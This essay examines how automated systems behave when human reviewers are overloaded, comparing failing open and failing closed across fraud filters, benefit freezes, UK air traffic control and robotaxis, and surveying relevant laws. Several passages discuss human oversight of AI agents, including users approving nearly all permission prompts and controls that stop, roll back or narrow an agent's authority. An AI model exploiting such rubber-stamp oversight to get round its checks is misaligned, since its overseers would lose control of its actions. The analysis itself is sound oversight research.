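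| Transactions | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Periods above 30% | Periods above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 24.1% | 23.2% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Card payments | 46.0% | 34.6% | 100% | 100% | 55.8% | 40.8% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 43.1% | 40.4% | 54.8% | 65.4% | 99.2% | 10.8% |

The card payments show the danger of planning for the average. In the 24-hour test, it took almost seven hours on average before the software was first allowed to decide any payment, and until then every payment went to review. About 5,800 payments arrived each hour. At six minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 580 people, compared with 200 in the median hour. A real bank would not have 380 spare reviewers, so most of the payments would have to wait, and the fallback would become a hold instead of a review.

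More caution increases the review workload. Old audits may understate the current risk, so the bank can add an allowance for how quickly fraud might have changed. If it assumes that the risk may rise by 5% of the limit every day, the software can no longer decide any of the online payments, so people have to review all of them. Collecting more evidence helps only up to a point, because audits also take reviewers' time. In one set of runs with the online payments, auditing 5% of transactions led to a review workload of 27.0%. Auditing 10% reduced it to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

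Deng simulated the audits and the delays in learning their results, and counted reviews without modelling working hours or queues, so the percentages are not forecasts for any real bank. They are still good evidence that a fallback to human review can create the most work for reviewers when the system has the least information, and that average workload is a poor guide to staffing.

### Limiting the reviewers' time

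*Flow-by-Flow* starts with a fixed limit on the time reviewers spend, such as 100 hours a week for the whole team. An institution would use its own records to set the limit just below the workload at which errors begin to rise. Each submission gets as much time as it needs, and reviewers carry unfinished work over to the next week. This protects the quality of review even if the institution misjudges how long each submission will take.

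The limit does not keep the backlog short. If submissions require more than 100 hours a week on average, the queue still keeps growing, so the institution must also restrict what enters it. The proposal does this without judging content, because software could judge wrongly and people would use up the time the restriction is meant to save. It combines an allowance for each identified sender with a score based on countable features. For a patent application, these could be the numbers of claims, pages and references, each divided by the typical number. The score is the product of these ratios, leaving out any below 1, so an application with twice the typical number of each would score 8.

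The sender of a submission that exceeds the allowance or a threshold score would have to meet a requirement that money cannot satisfy, since a fee high enough to deter a rich sender would exclude many others. The paper's example is waiting in person at an office. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a submission that scores eight times the threshold would require 16 hours. The example is meant only to show that such a rule is possible, and the paper does not recommend it.

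The argument for restricting submissions is that growth soon uses up added review capacity. If work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones saturation by only 2.6 years. In a simulation in *Flow-by-Flow*, combining a submission limit with the score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with increasing review capacity alone. The result depends on assumed ranges for every parameter, and the benefit disappears in most runs if senders learn to evade the score within about six years. The per-sender allowance is more robust because it still limits submissions after senders have learned to manipulate the score.

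In the median run, the combined rules for restricting entry would have to turn away or delay half of the demand by the tenth year. Without them, 82% of the demand would exceed capacity and receive hurried review or none. The restrictions are preferable if proper review matters more than prompt review, but people whose cases are turned away or delayed may disagree.

### What the models leave out

Wang and Rachev's model and the others that price the queue assume that reviewers are always right. In the three-choice example, if reviewers miss 30% of fraudulent payments, as the radiologists did with cancers in their normal work, a review costs an additional 300*p* in missed fraud. Even with no wait, review is then worthwhile only for fraud probabilities between 0.7% and 7.6%, rather than up to 83%. With a 12% miss rate, the upper limit is about 17%. For riskier payments, refusing outright is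 cheaper than relying on a reviewer who might miss the fraud. The error rate may also rise with the workload. Each extra escalation would then make other reviews less accurate as well as slower, and a shadow price based only on delay would be too low.

The models also treat arrivals as independent of the escalation rule, although an attacker can flood the queue to raise the threshold. In the simulation above, raising the shadow price from 0 to 6 would let a post with a score of 0.35 pass without review in normal conditions. Adding refusal would shift some of the harm to legitimate customers whom a reviewer would have cleared. The sender's allowance in *Flow-by-Flow* addresses this problem more directly, though an attacker may accept the wait. If a submission scores twice the threshold and is worth 10,000 to a sender whose time costs 30 an hour, the base waiting time would have to exceed 166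 hours to deter the sender.

The hardest omission to repair is the harm that delay does to people outside the organisation. Wang and Rachev measure delay by the organisation's own losses, such as lost customers and regulatory penalties. A bank that makes people wait may lose their business, but someone claiming unemployment benefits cannot take the claim to another agency. If the agency counts only its own losses, its cost of delay is close to zero. Under the model, it should then escalate almost every doubtful claim and let the claimants wait.

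The same problem affects the choice between approval and refusal. Suppose nobody can review or tell apart the 90 fraudulent payments and 1,998 good ones that the earlier filter flags. At the example's costs, approving them all loses $90,000 and refusing them all loses about $60,000, so the bank should refuse. But if each wrongful refusal costs more than about $45, approving them all loses less. A bank that counts only its own $30 loss in fees and goodwill would therefore make the wrong choice if the customer also lost $20 because the payment failed.

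## What the law requires when no reviewer is available

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, but few require an organisation to employ enough reviewers to do this properly. When reviewers are overloaded, the outcome therefore often depends on whether the law sets a deadline and what legally happens when it passes.

| Rule | Must a person be involved? | Must there be enough people? | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
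|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, to oversee high-risk systems | No number; overseers need "support" | None | Not applicable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with three exceptions | No | One month to answer a request for human intervention, extendable to three | The person can complain to a regulator or sue |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Yes, when a user complains | No, but the largest platforms must publish staff numbers | "Without undue delay" | The user can go to an outside body or a court |
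| Arizona HB 2175 | Yes, before a medical denial | No | None of its own | Depends on other insurance law |
| UK payment rules of 2024 | No | No | Fourth business day after the order | The bank must pay or have a lawful reason to refuse |
| California AB 1777 | Yes, to answer emergency officials | Yes, for every call | 30 seconds | The company cannot certify the compliance it needs to renew its permit |

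### Oversight without a workload limit

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness or entitlement to public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

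Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no maximum workload and leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources. Organisations must also follow the developer's instructions for use, so if those instructions cap the number of cases per reviewer, exceeding the cap could breach the Act.

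The Act is much clearer about systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, so the system must fail closed if no reviewers are available. This protects the person identified, since the action would usually be against them.

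Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act excludes financial fraud detection from its high-risk credit category, so a bank's payment filter would not be high-risk on that ground.

### Automatic refusals under the GDPR

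The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts automatic refusals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender that lets software refuse the applications its staff have no time to read must therefore qualify for one of three exceptions.

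The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Overload can sometimes support the contract exception. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out irrelevant ones. That example concerns an exceptional volume, so it would give less support to a lender with too few reviewers for its normal workload.

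Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision, so some refused cases return to the reviewers. Suppose seven reviewers can together handle 70 cases an hour but receive 120, and one in five applicants refused by the software asks for a human review. If contested cases take as long as new ones, the team can review 57.5 new cases an hour. The software refuses the other 62.5, and 12.5 of those return for review.

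The organisation has one month to respond to such a request. It can take two more months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary. In its guidance on requests for access to data, which have the same time limit, the European Data Protection Board accepts a temporary surge in requests as a possible reason for an extension, but expects organisations to cope in normal conditions.

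An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by holding cases instead of refusing them. This is risky, because the preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and freezing someone's income for months affects them about as much as refusing it would. It is unsettled how long a hold must last before it counts as a decision.

### When a human signature is not enough

Hurried review can also breach Article 22. According to the data protection authorities' guidance, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful: the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, the decision is still fully automated. A growing workload can therefore make a lawful process unlawful even if the software does not change.

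Courts have examined how decisions were actually made, even when a human formally approved them. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and said that employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that the employees' role had been more than symbolic. In the *SCHUFA* case later that year, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that reviewers almost always follow might itself count as an automated decision.

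Proving that a review was meaningful is difficult when the only record is an approval. Most of Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved a clearly dangerous command. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) warns that US lawmakers who require human review may mistake a person's presence for judgement. In his research, people who had come to rely on direct answers from AI missed even obvious errors. He recommends checking whether reviewers have time to scrutinise decisions and can still detect the system's failures after long use. The results of these checks would also be much better evidence for a court than a log of approvals.

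### Complaints that software may not settle

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows software to remove a post without human involvement, provided the platform gives its reasons and discloses that it used automation. If the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means.

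"Supervision" is vague when applied to a process that handles tens of millions of complaints every six months. A platform might argue that an employee who approves a rule for settling thousands of similar complaints is supervising each decision. The ban on purely automated decisions suggests that a person must contribute something to each decision, but the article does not specify how much.

The post stays down while the complaint waits, so slow review prolongs the effect of a wrong removal. The platform can't clear its backlog by letting software reject complaints. The wording also rules out letting software uphold them, though the platform can still restore posts on its own initiative, as Facebook did in bulk in 2020. The largest platforms must publish how many people moderate content in each EU language. Outsiders can compare these figures with the number of complaints, but can't make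 a similar comparison for robotaxi companies that keep their request rates secret.

### Medical claims that nobody has reviewed

US health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review any denial that involves medical necessity or calls for medical judgement before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and cannot rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

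The Arizona law requires this review for denials but not for approvals, so an insurer whose reviewers are all busy cannot let software deny a claim. It can approve the claim or hold it until a reviewer is free, but other insurance rules limit how long it can wait. If no reviewer is free by that deadline, the insurer has to fail open and approve the claim to comply with the law.

This makes understaffing expensive for the insurer. Suppose it receives 50 more claims an hour than its reviewers can handle, each worth $300, and one in five is for unnecessary care. Approving them all would waste $3,000 an hour. Five more clinicians could review the surplus at ten claims an hour each, and at $150 an hour each they would cost $750 an hour. If the insurer could deny the surplus automatically, it would save $15,000 an hour, and patients would bear the cost of 40 wrongful denials.

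California goes further than Arizona in one respect. Since 2025, its SB 1120 has forbidden software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, so an automatic hold could be unlawful as well as an automatic denial.

If the insurer misses its deadline, the result depends on the type of insurance:

- Michigan treats a request for advance approval as granted.
- Medicare Advantage, a programme of private plans mainly for older Americans, treats the missed deadline as a refusal that the patient can appeal. The plan hears the appeal first, but if it is late again, it must send the case to an independent reviewer.
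- Under federal rules for employers' health plans, the patient can treat the internal process as exhausted and go to court.

Michigan's rule gives patients the treatment, while the Medicare rule gives them a way out of a wait that might otherwise be indefinite. The right to sue is much less useful to someone who needs an operation next week. State laws such as Arizona's generally do not cover plans that employers fund themselves, so many workers have only the federal protection.

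Insurers can still try to meet a review requirement by having doctors sign decisions they have barely reviewed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. At six minutes per request, it would have taken 30,000 hours. Cigna said the process covered low-cost tests and procedures and sped up payments to doctors. Such a process is hard to defend under a requirement for individual review and independent judgement, but a regulator would need timing data to detect it.

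Suspending public benefits can also be unlawful. In *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), the US Supreme Court stopped California from suspending unemployment benefits whenever an employer appealed against a worker's award, because federal law required the state to use methods likely to ensure full payment when due. California's freeze of 1.1 million claims in 2020 differed because the state had a specific suspicion of fraud, so the ruling does not prove the freeze was unlawful. But after the ruling, a state cannot assume that stopping a payment while it investigates is lawful.

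### A time limit on suspicious payments

UK banks must normally complete a domestic payment by the end of the business day after the customer orders it. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, allow a longer delay if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has defrauded the customer into paying. The bank must also need the time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. A payment ordered on a Monday can then wait until the end of Friday.

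When the time is up, the bank must make or refuse the payment. The underlying regulations allow a refusal only if the payment would breach the terms of the account or another law. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and what they can do to end it, unless telling them would be unlawful, and it must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes. The customer therefore bears less of the cost than a taxpayer whose refund the IRS holds.

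The extra days give an overloaded review team little relief, because the bank must establish reasonable grounds for suspecting fraud by the end of the first business day after the order, and a long queue is not itself such a ground. If the software's risk score is not enough and a person has to review the case, a payment ordered late on Monday leaves only Tuesday's eight working hours for that review. A team that clears 70 cases an hour reaches this limit when 560 cases are waiting. If 120 cases arrive each hour, the queue reaches that size in just over 11 hours.

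### Thirty seconds for emergency officials

California's AB 1777 is the clearest example of a duty with a specific time limit. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires robotaxi companies to staff a telephone line so that a person answers emergency officials within 30 seconds. That person must know what all the company's cars are doing and be able to stop a car, have it moved or let the official move it. The same limit applies to a voice device in each car. The 53-minute hold during the San Francisco blackout was 106 times the limit.

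The 30-second limit covers calls from officials but not the cars' requests for advice, so a company could meet it while its cars waited at dark intersections. Officials can also order a company to keep its fleet away from an emergency, and the company must pass the order to its cars within two minutes. This would reduce the number of cars that need help near the scene.

The rule took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in holiday gridlock in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Answering the telephone quickly would not have moved the cars with flat batteries. On 8 July, the federal road safety regulator told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements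 For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

No penalty for a slow answer appears to have become public by mid-November. The statute's own sanction is indirect, since it bars California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from renewing, reinstating or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it complies. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, as the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) explains. New regulations that month also let it reduce a company's fleet, hours or area. A smaller fleet produces fewer requests, so the DMV can in effect impose load shedding.

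The DMV has shown that it will restrict a robotaxi service. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November. The order concerned the cars' behaviour in construction zones, so it is not evidence of how quickly the company answers its hotline.

From July 2028, a newer California law, SB 1246, will require companies to have enough staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which a remote worker's support is requested, which appears to include requests from the cars themselves. The only exception is a wider telecommunications failure that cuts a car's mobile connection. A surge like the one in December 2025, when most cars apparently stayed connected, would probably not excuse a late response.

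Enforcing this duty will still depend mainly on the DMV. Cities will be able to sue over other parts of the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 if a company fails to send a technician immediately and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. These penalties do not apply when a remote worker is slow to answer.

### Can a law require enough reviewers?

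An early version of SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, and a later version one for every five. For a fleet of 3,000, the later version would have required 600 people on duty, compared with the 70 Waymo had in February 2026. Keeping 600 people on duty around the clock would take about 2,520 employees working 40 hours a week.

The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) makes the good objection that a ratio of workers to cars ignores how often the cars need help. If each car needs one minute of help every five hours, 3,000 cars keep only ten people busy. A disaster in which every car needed two minutes of help in every ten would occupy all 600 workers the ratio requires. The ratio is therefore far too high for an ordinary day and right only for an emergency of that particular size.

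The research behind the one-to-five ratio is also a poor match for the work Waymo's agents do. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cites a study by Bogg and Birrell in which people who monitored automated vehicles did best with five, but Waymo's agents only answer requests. The committee also thought a fixed ratio would become outdated as the cars improved, and recommended removing it.

Lawmakers replaced the ratio with a duty to respond immediately to every request. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called the new staffing requirements "not unreasonable on their face". But no company can guarantee to meet this duty if it is read literally, because requests arrive at random and can always outnumber the people available to answer them. Even with 14 reviewers, twice the earlier team, and the ordinary rate of 60 cases an hour, about one case in 250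 would arrive when everyone was busy.

A capacity duty can also overload someone else. The same committee warned that a broad definition of a fleetwide emergency could overwhelm emergency officials with notices about minor incidents. The final law requires a notice only when a shared fault affects a substantial number of cars.

These objections are much stronger against a fixed headcount than against a response-time standard. A company can meet a response-time standard by hiring people, reducing how often its cars need human help, or running fewer cars. San Francisco's mayor has asked the state to require proof that companies are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic, according to KQED. Such a requirement could show whether a company has enough capacity before the next emergency, without prescribing how it gets there.

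The duty can require few staff if it covers only the most urgent requests. If the city's 31 calls to Waymo's hotline during the blackout had arrived independently over six hours and each had taken ten minutes, four dedicated people could have answered about 99% of them without a wait. If all 31 had come within one hour, 12 people would have been enough. Answering every car's request immediately would take far more people.

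Emergency call centres cannot control how many people call, and they already work to a standard that allows for random peaks. California's benchmark is to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds. The City of San Francisco says it met this benchmark in October 2025 for the first time since January 2022, and attributes the improvement partly to hiring and training dispatchers. A percentage target makes such a shortfall measurable without treating every late answer as a breach. AB 1777 has no such allowance, so a single call answered after 31 seconds breaks the rule.

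## When failing closed is the right default, and how its cost can be limited

The law often leaves designers to decide what a system should do when its reviewers fall behind. Many choose refusal because they judge that a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong approval. The table compares the earlier cases with the failure on 28 August 2023 of the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace. The software shut itself down, and the people who took over could do less than a tenth of its work.

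| Case | Cause of overload | Response | Who noticed | Who paid | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2025 | A blackout led hundreds of cars to ask for help | Cars waited in the road | Everyone nearby, within hours | Other road users and people who needed emergency crews | Not for delayed emergency crews |
| California benefits, 2020 | One screening flagged 1.1 million claims | The state froze payments | Claimants, when the money stopped | Claimants | Mostly, by paying late |
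| US tax refunds, 2026 | Filters selected 2.6 million returns, and staff answered one call in five | The IRS held refunds | Taxpayers who missed the money | Taxpayers | Mostly, by paying late |
| UK air traffic, 2023 | Software stopped, leaving every flight plan to people | Flights stayed on the ground | Airlines and passengers, within hours | Airlines and passengers | Partly, through refunds and later flights |
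| YouTube, 2020 | Moderators went home | Software removed videos nobody had checked | Creators | Creators | Yes, but usually only after an appeal |
| Instagram, 2020 | Moderators went home | Harmful posts stayed up | Readers of Facebook's figures, months later | People who saw the posts | No |
| U.S. Bank, 2009–2014 | More suspicious accounts than investigators could examine | Software dropped the excess alerts | Staff who tested below the limits | Victims of crime, and later the bank | Rarely |
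| Hospital drug warnings, 2010–2013 | Warnings interrupted routine work | Clinicians overrode over 99% | Researchers | Patients, if a warning was right | Not always |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Frequent permission prompts | Users approved nearly all of them | Anthropic, through a test | Users, if a command did damage | Depends on the command |
| Company code review, 2024–2026 | AI tools tripled the number of changes | Reviewers approved more without comment | Researchers | Not yet known | Usually, once someone finds the fault |

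When a system failed closed, the people it refused usually noticed quickly. Hardly anyone had a reason to complain about Instagram's missing removals or U.S. Bank's dropped alerts. In the last three rows, only researchers or a deliberate test revealed how inattentive people were.

The table can't show which response is more common or does more harm overall. Systems that fail closed attract complaints and press coverage, so the public record probably underrepresents those that quietly let things through. The table does show that the people who set staffing levels rarely suffered the main harm.

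### The argument for withholding

Computer security has long favoured refusal by default. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed *fail-safe defaults* among their design principles, meaning that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. For example, the system refuses to open a file unless the user has permission.

The same reasoning applies to a review queue:

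- The system escalated the case because it could not settle it.
- No reviewer has looked at the case, so nobody knows more than the system did.
- Withholding the action does less harm than taking it wrongly, or harm that is easier to reverse.
- The system should therefore withhold the action until a reviewer is free.

This argument is convincing for a single dangerous request. If a coding agent asks to delete a database while its user is at lunch, waiting delays the work by an hour, but the deletion may be permanent. The argument is weaker for a benefit claimant or a taxpayer. Unlike most people who lack permission to open a file, most people in a review queue are entitled to what they asked for, and they may already have sent all the evidence they have.

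### One flight plan and 700,000 passengers

Air traffic control is close to an ideal case for failing closed, because false data could contribute to a collision. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the failure in August 2023. NATS (En Route), or NERL, is the UK's main air traffic control provider. At 8:32 a.m. on a busy public holiday, it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

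NERL's software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and selected the code DVL. The code can mean Deauville in France, which was on the route, but in the airline's filed plan it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that no false data could reach the controllers. A backup took over, ran the same program on the same plan and disconnected as well. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

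Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handles 700 to 800 in a busy hour. Controllers still had four hours of stored data, and staff spent most of their time keeping it accurate for aircraft already in the air. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, limited flights through UK airspace to 360 an hour from 11 a.m. and to 30 an hour from 1 p.m. The software was working again at 2:27 p.m., and the last limits ended at 6:03 p.m.

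Nobody reported a safety incident resulting directly from the failure, but it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them, and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. Some did not get home until the end of the week. The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for the airlines.

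Suppose a collision between two airliners would kill 400 people, and society values preventing each death at £2 million. The closure was then worth its cost only if, without it, the chance of such a collision was about one in ten or higher. One misread plan among hundreds of correct ones probably posed a far smaller risk. But the software could not detect that only one plan was at fault, and nobody knew at 8:32 how long the repair would take.

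Refusing the doubtful plan was therefore reasonable, but refusing every other plan was much harder to justify. The review panel concluded that the system should have had a better way to contain the problem, such as setting that one plan aside and continuing with the rest. NERL replied that the software couldn't determine whether the fault affected one plan or many. Its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, added that removing a plan could corrupt later messages that update it.

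These were reasonable concerns, but NERL's own tests in June 2024 weakened them. The 2018 version of the software would have failed closed only for this plan, sending it to a person and continuing to process the others. The supplier left out the necessary check when it rewrote the program in 2021, so the new version failed closed for all flights.

### What overload does to the argument

A system's inability to settle a case is weak evidence that the case is harmful. Let *p* be the chance that an escalated case is harmful, *H* the harm from wrongly allowing it and *D* the harm from wrongly withholding it. On average, withholding does less harm if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or

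*H*/*D* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The fraud filter in the first example flagged about 22 good payments for each fraudulent one. If nobody can tell them apart, holding them all is right only when allowing a fraudulent payment is more than about 22 times as bad as stopping a good one.

There are also cases where someone knows more than the system did. The IRS, for example, released some returns without the taxpayer's help. A sudden surge in escalations can also point to a single cause. Hundreds of Waymo cars sent queries about dark traffic signals within an hour, and one decision about the power cut could have answered many of them. When escalations are correlated, a reviewer should look for the common cause before working through the cases one by one.

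Delay can cause harm that later compensation cannot undo. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel heard from a disabled passenger whose flight home from Portugal was a day late. Airline staff repeatedly refused her the wheelchair she had booked, and several months later she had still not fully recovered. Other passengers could not reach medication in their checked suitcases. In the formula, *D* grows with time, so a refusal that is right for the first hour may be wrong after a week.

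The argument also assumes that stopping is safe. *Security Design Principles*, a review of lists such as the one from 1975, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave. Similarly, NERL restricted departures but kept guiding aircraft already in flight. Waymo's cars had no similar provision when they stopped in an intersection. A designer therefore has to consider what happens to those already partway through an action when the system closes.

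Anyone who floods a fail-closed queue can shut out everyone else. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised release and modification of information.

A single flight plan caused the UK failure, without a flood of inputs or an attacker. The plan stayed at the front of the incoming queue because the software never confirmed that it had finished processing it. Each time engineers reconnected the system, the same plan arrived and shut it down again. This continued for more than four hours, until the supplier's engineers realised that the plan had to be moved to a separate queue.

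An organisation that doesn't pay for its refusals has little reason to prevent them. NERL expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its 2023 targets, roughly 2% of the failure's total cost. The targets measure minutes of delay but not cancellations, so they understate the harm when airlines cancel many flights.

NERL argued that greater liability could discourage it from restricting flights for safety. This is a serious concern, because a company that pays for refusals but not for dangerous approvals has a reason to fail open. The panel replied that NERL's licence, the law and the company's culture already put safety first. It recommended stronger incentives but not unlimited liability. For comparison, it described the rules for offshore electricity cables, whose owners can lose up to 10% of annual revenue in each of five years after a serious outage.

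### Visible queues and hidden errors

Supporters of failing closed can reply that a closed queue at least attracts attention. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point about software faults. A mistake in a system that requires permission tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a system that only excludes known threats tends to let people in and may go unnoticed.

The cases support this. NERL's incident managers knew about the failure within an hour, and the software was running again within six hours. Waymo changed its confirmation rule within about six weeks. U.S. Bank kept its caps for years, even though its own staff had measured what the caps caused it to miss.

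However, attention to a failure does not always lead to lasting repairs. After a major NERL failure in December 2014, an inquiry criticised the industry's lack of planning for such events, and a decade later the Civil Aviation Authority's panel still found room for improvement. The panel made 34 recommendations to the industry, the regulator and the government. The Civil Aviation Authority (2025) counted 18 as complete at the end of April 2025, 20 months after the August 2023 failure. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Addendum* (2026) reports that all 34 were complete or part of continuing work by June 2026.

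The pressure also depends on who is waiting and where. Crowds at Gatwick and Heathrow made the news the same day. American victims of tax identity theft wait far longer, but they are scattered across the country and each sees only their own delay.

A manager who responds only to complaints will also tend to move from failing closed to failing open. Approving more cases without review is a cheaper and quicker way to shorten the queue than hiring reviewers. The people the organisation used to refuse will stop complaining, and those harmed by wrong approvals may never learn the cause. To prevent this shift, someone has to measure wrong approvals as carefully as customers report wrong refusals.

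Failing closed is the right default if a wrong approval could do severe or permanent harm, stopping is safe, and the people affected can wait as long as a review is likely to take. A coding agent's request to delete files usually meets these conditions. A benefit payment may meet them for a few days but not for several months, and a car in an intersection does not meet them. The default should therefore depend on the type of action and the length of the wait.

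### Time limits on holds

With a time limit, people know when a hold will end, but reviewers can't review any more cases than before. Suppose 120 cases arrive each hour and the team of seven can review 70. Whatever the limit, about 50 cases an hour, or 42%, will eventually expire without review.

If the overload continues and the team works in order of arrival, the wait grows until it reaches the time limit. Almost everyone then waits that long, whether the limit is one hour or 24. Reviewers examine the same number of cases either way, so a longer limit only adds delay.

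A longer limit is useful if the surge is short. After four hours at this rate, a new case waits just under three hours. A four-hour limit lets the team review the whole backlog if arrivals then return to normal, but a one-hour limit would cause many cases to expire. The designer therefore needs to estimate how long surges usually last.

If the expired cases are typical, automatically approving them at the deadline lets through 42% of the harmful cases, while automatically refusing them turns away 42% of the harmless ones. A sensible compromise is to approve small, recoverable transactions and refuse the rest.

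### Partial service

A system can often provide part of what people need while review is unavailable. NERL's 2018 software would have done so by setting aside one plan, and Waymo could have completed existing trips while refusing new bookings.

Partial payment is another option. If California had paid half of the average weekly benefit of $330 on every frozen claim, the 600,000 legitimate claimants would have received $99 million a week. Up to $82.5 million a week would have gone to thieves through the other 500,000 claims. Compared with a complete freeze, this halves both the money withheld from honest people and the money kept from thieves. It is still probably an improvement, because losing the first half of a benefit, which pays for food and rent, does more harm than losing the second half. The state would permanently lose some money.

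Making an action reversible also reduces the need to withhold it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that reviewers be able to stop an AI agent, revoke its tool access and roll back its staged actions. For example, a purchasing agent could reserve goods during a review and cancel the order if the reviewer rejects it. This shifts some of the burden to the supplier, which cannot sell the reserved goods to anyone else in the meantime.

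*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a form of partial service for AI agents that act under legal instruments. Software checks these instruments before each action, and if an agent departs from its normal behaviour, the software can narrow what the agent may do without shutting it down. This limits the damage from a faulty agent, but according to the paper, a wrongful restriction could put the agent's owner in breach of contract. For contracts between organisations, both parties would therefore agree in advance how far the software may restrict an agent.

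### Priority by harm

Reviewers can do more good in the same hours if they see the most important cases first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserving human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. This approach ranks cases by what could go wrong if the system acts.

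A fair ranking also has to include the harm of waiting. Two benefit claims may be equally likely to be fraudulent, but one claimant may have savings while the other is about to lose their home. During the UK failure, NERL let some priority flights depart outside the limits. But it had no direct information about the passengers, so it could not have favoured a flight because someone on board was running out of medication.

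Suppose 20 of the 120 cases that arrive each hour are urgent. If the team reviews these first, it still has time for 50 of the other 100. Urgent cases barely wait, but half of the others never reach a reviewer. If applicants learn that urgent cases go first and 80 an hour claim urgency, those cases alone exceed the team's capacity of 70 an hour.

Asking for evidence of urgency would discourage false claims, but checking it takes time away from reviews, and the requirement can exclude people who find it hard to produce documents. A simple rule based on information the organisation already has, such as moving a case up after a second missed payment, would be less precise but take much less work to run.

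### Limits on intake

An organisation can also limit new cases to the number its reviewers can handle. The UK flight limits did this by allocating departure slots, and fewer were allocated as staff found it harder to keep their data current. This kept some people on the ground, but controllers never had more traffic than they could manage.

Early notice reduces the harm from such limits, because a traveller who learns of a cancellation at home is better off than one who learns of it at the airport. NERL first formally contacted Eurocontrol about restrictions at 10:43, more than two hours after the failure. Airlines and airports told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare, but NERL feared that warnings about problems it soon fixed would cause unnecessary disruption. The airlines' argument is stronger when a failure has already stopped both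 systems, since they can discount a warning that turns out to be unnecessary.

Limits on intake are easier to apply to AI agents, because a pause does not harm the agent, although it may harm the people who rely on its work. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the organisation set an agent's escalation rate in advance. If the agent exceeded that rate, the software could narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver.

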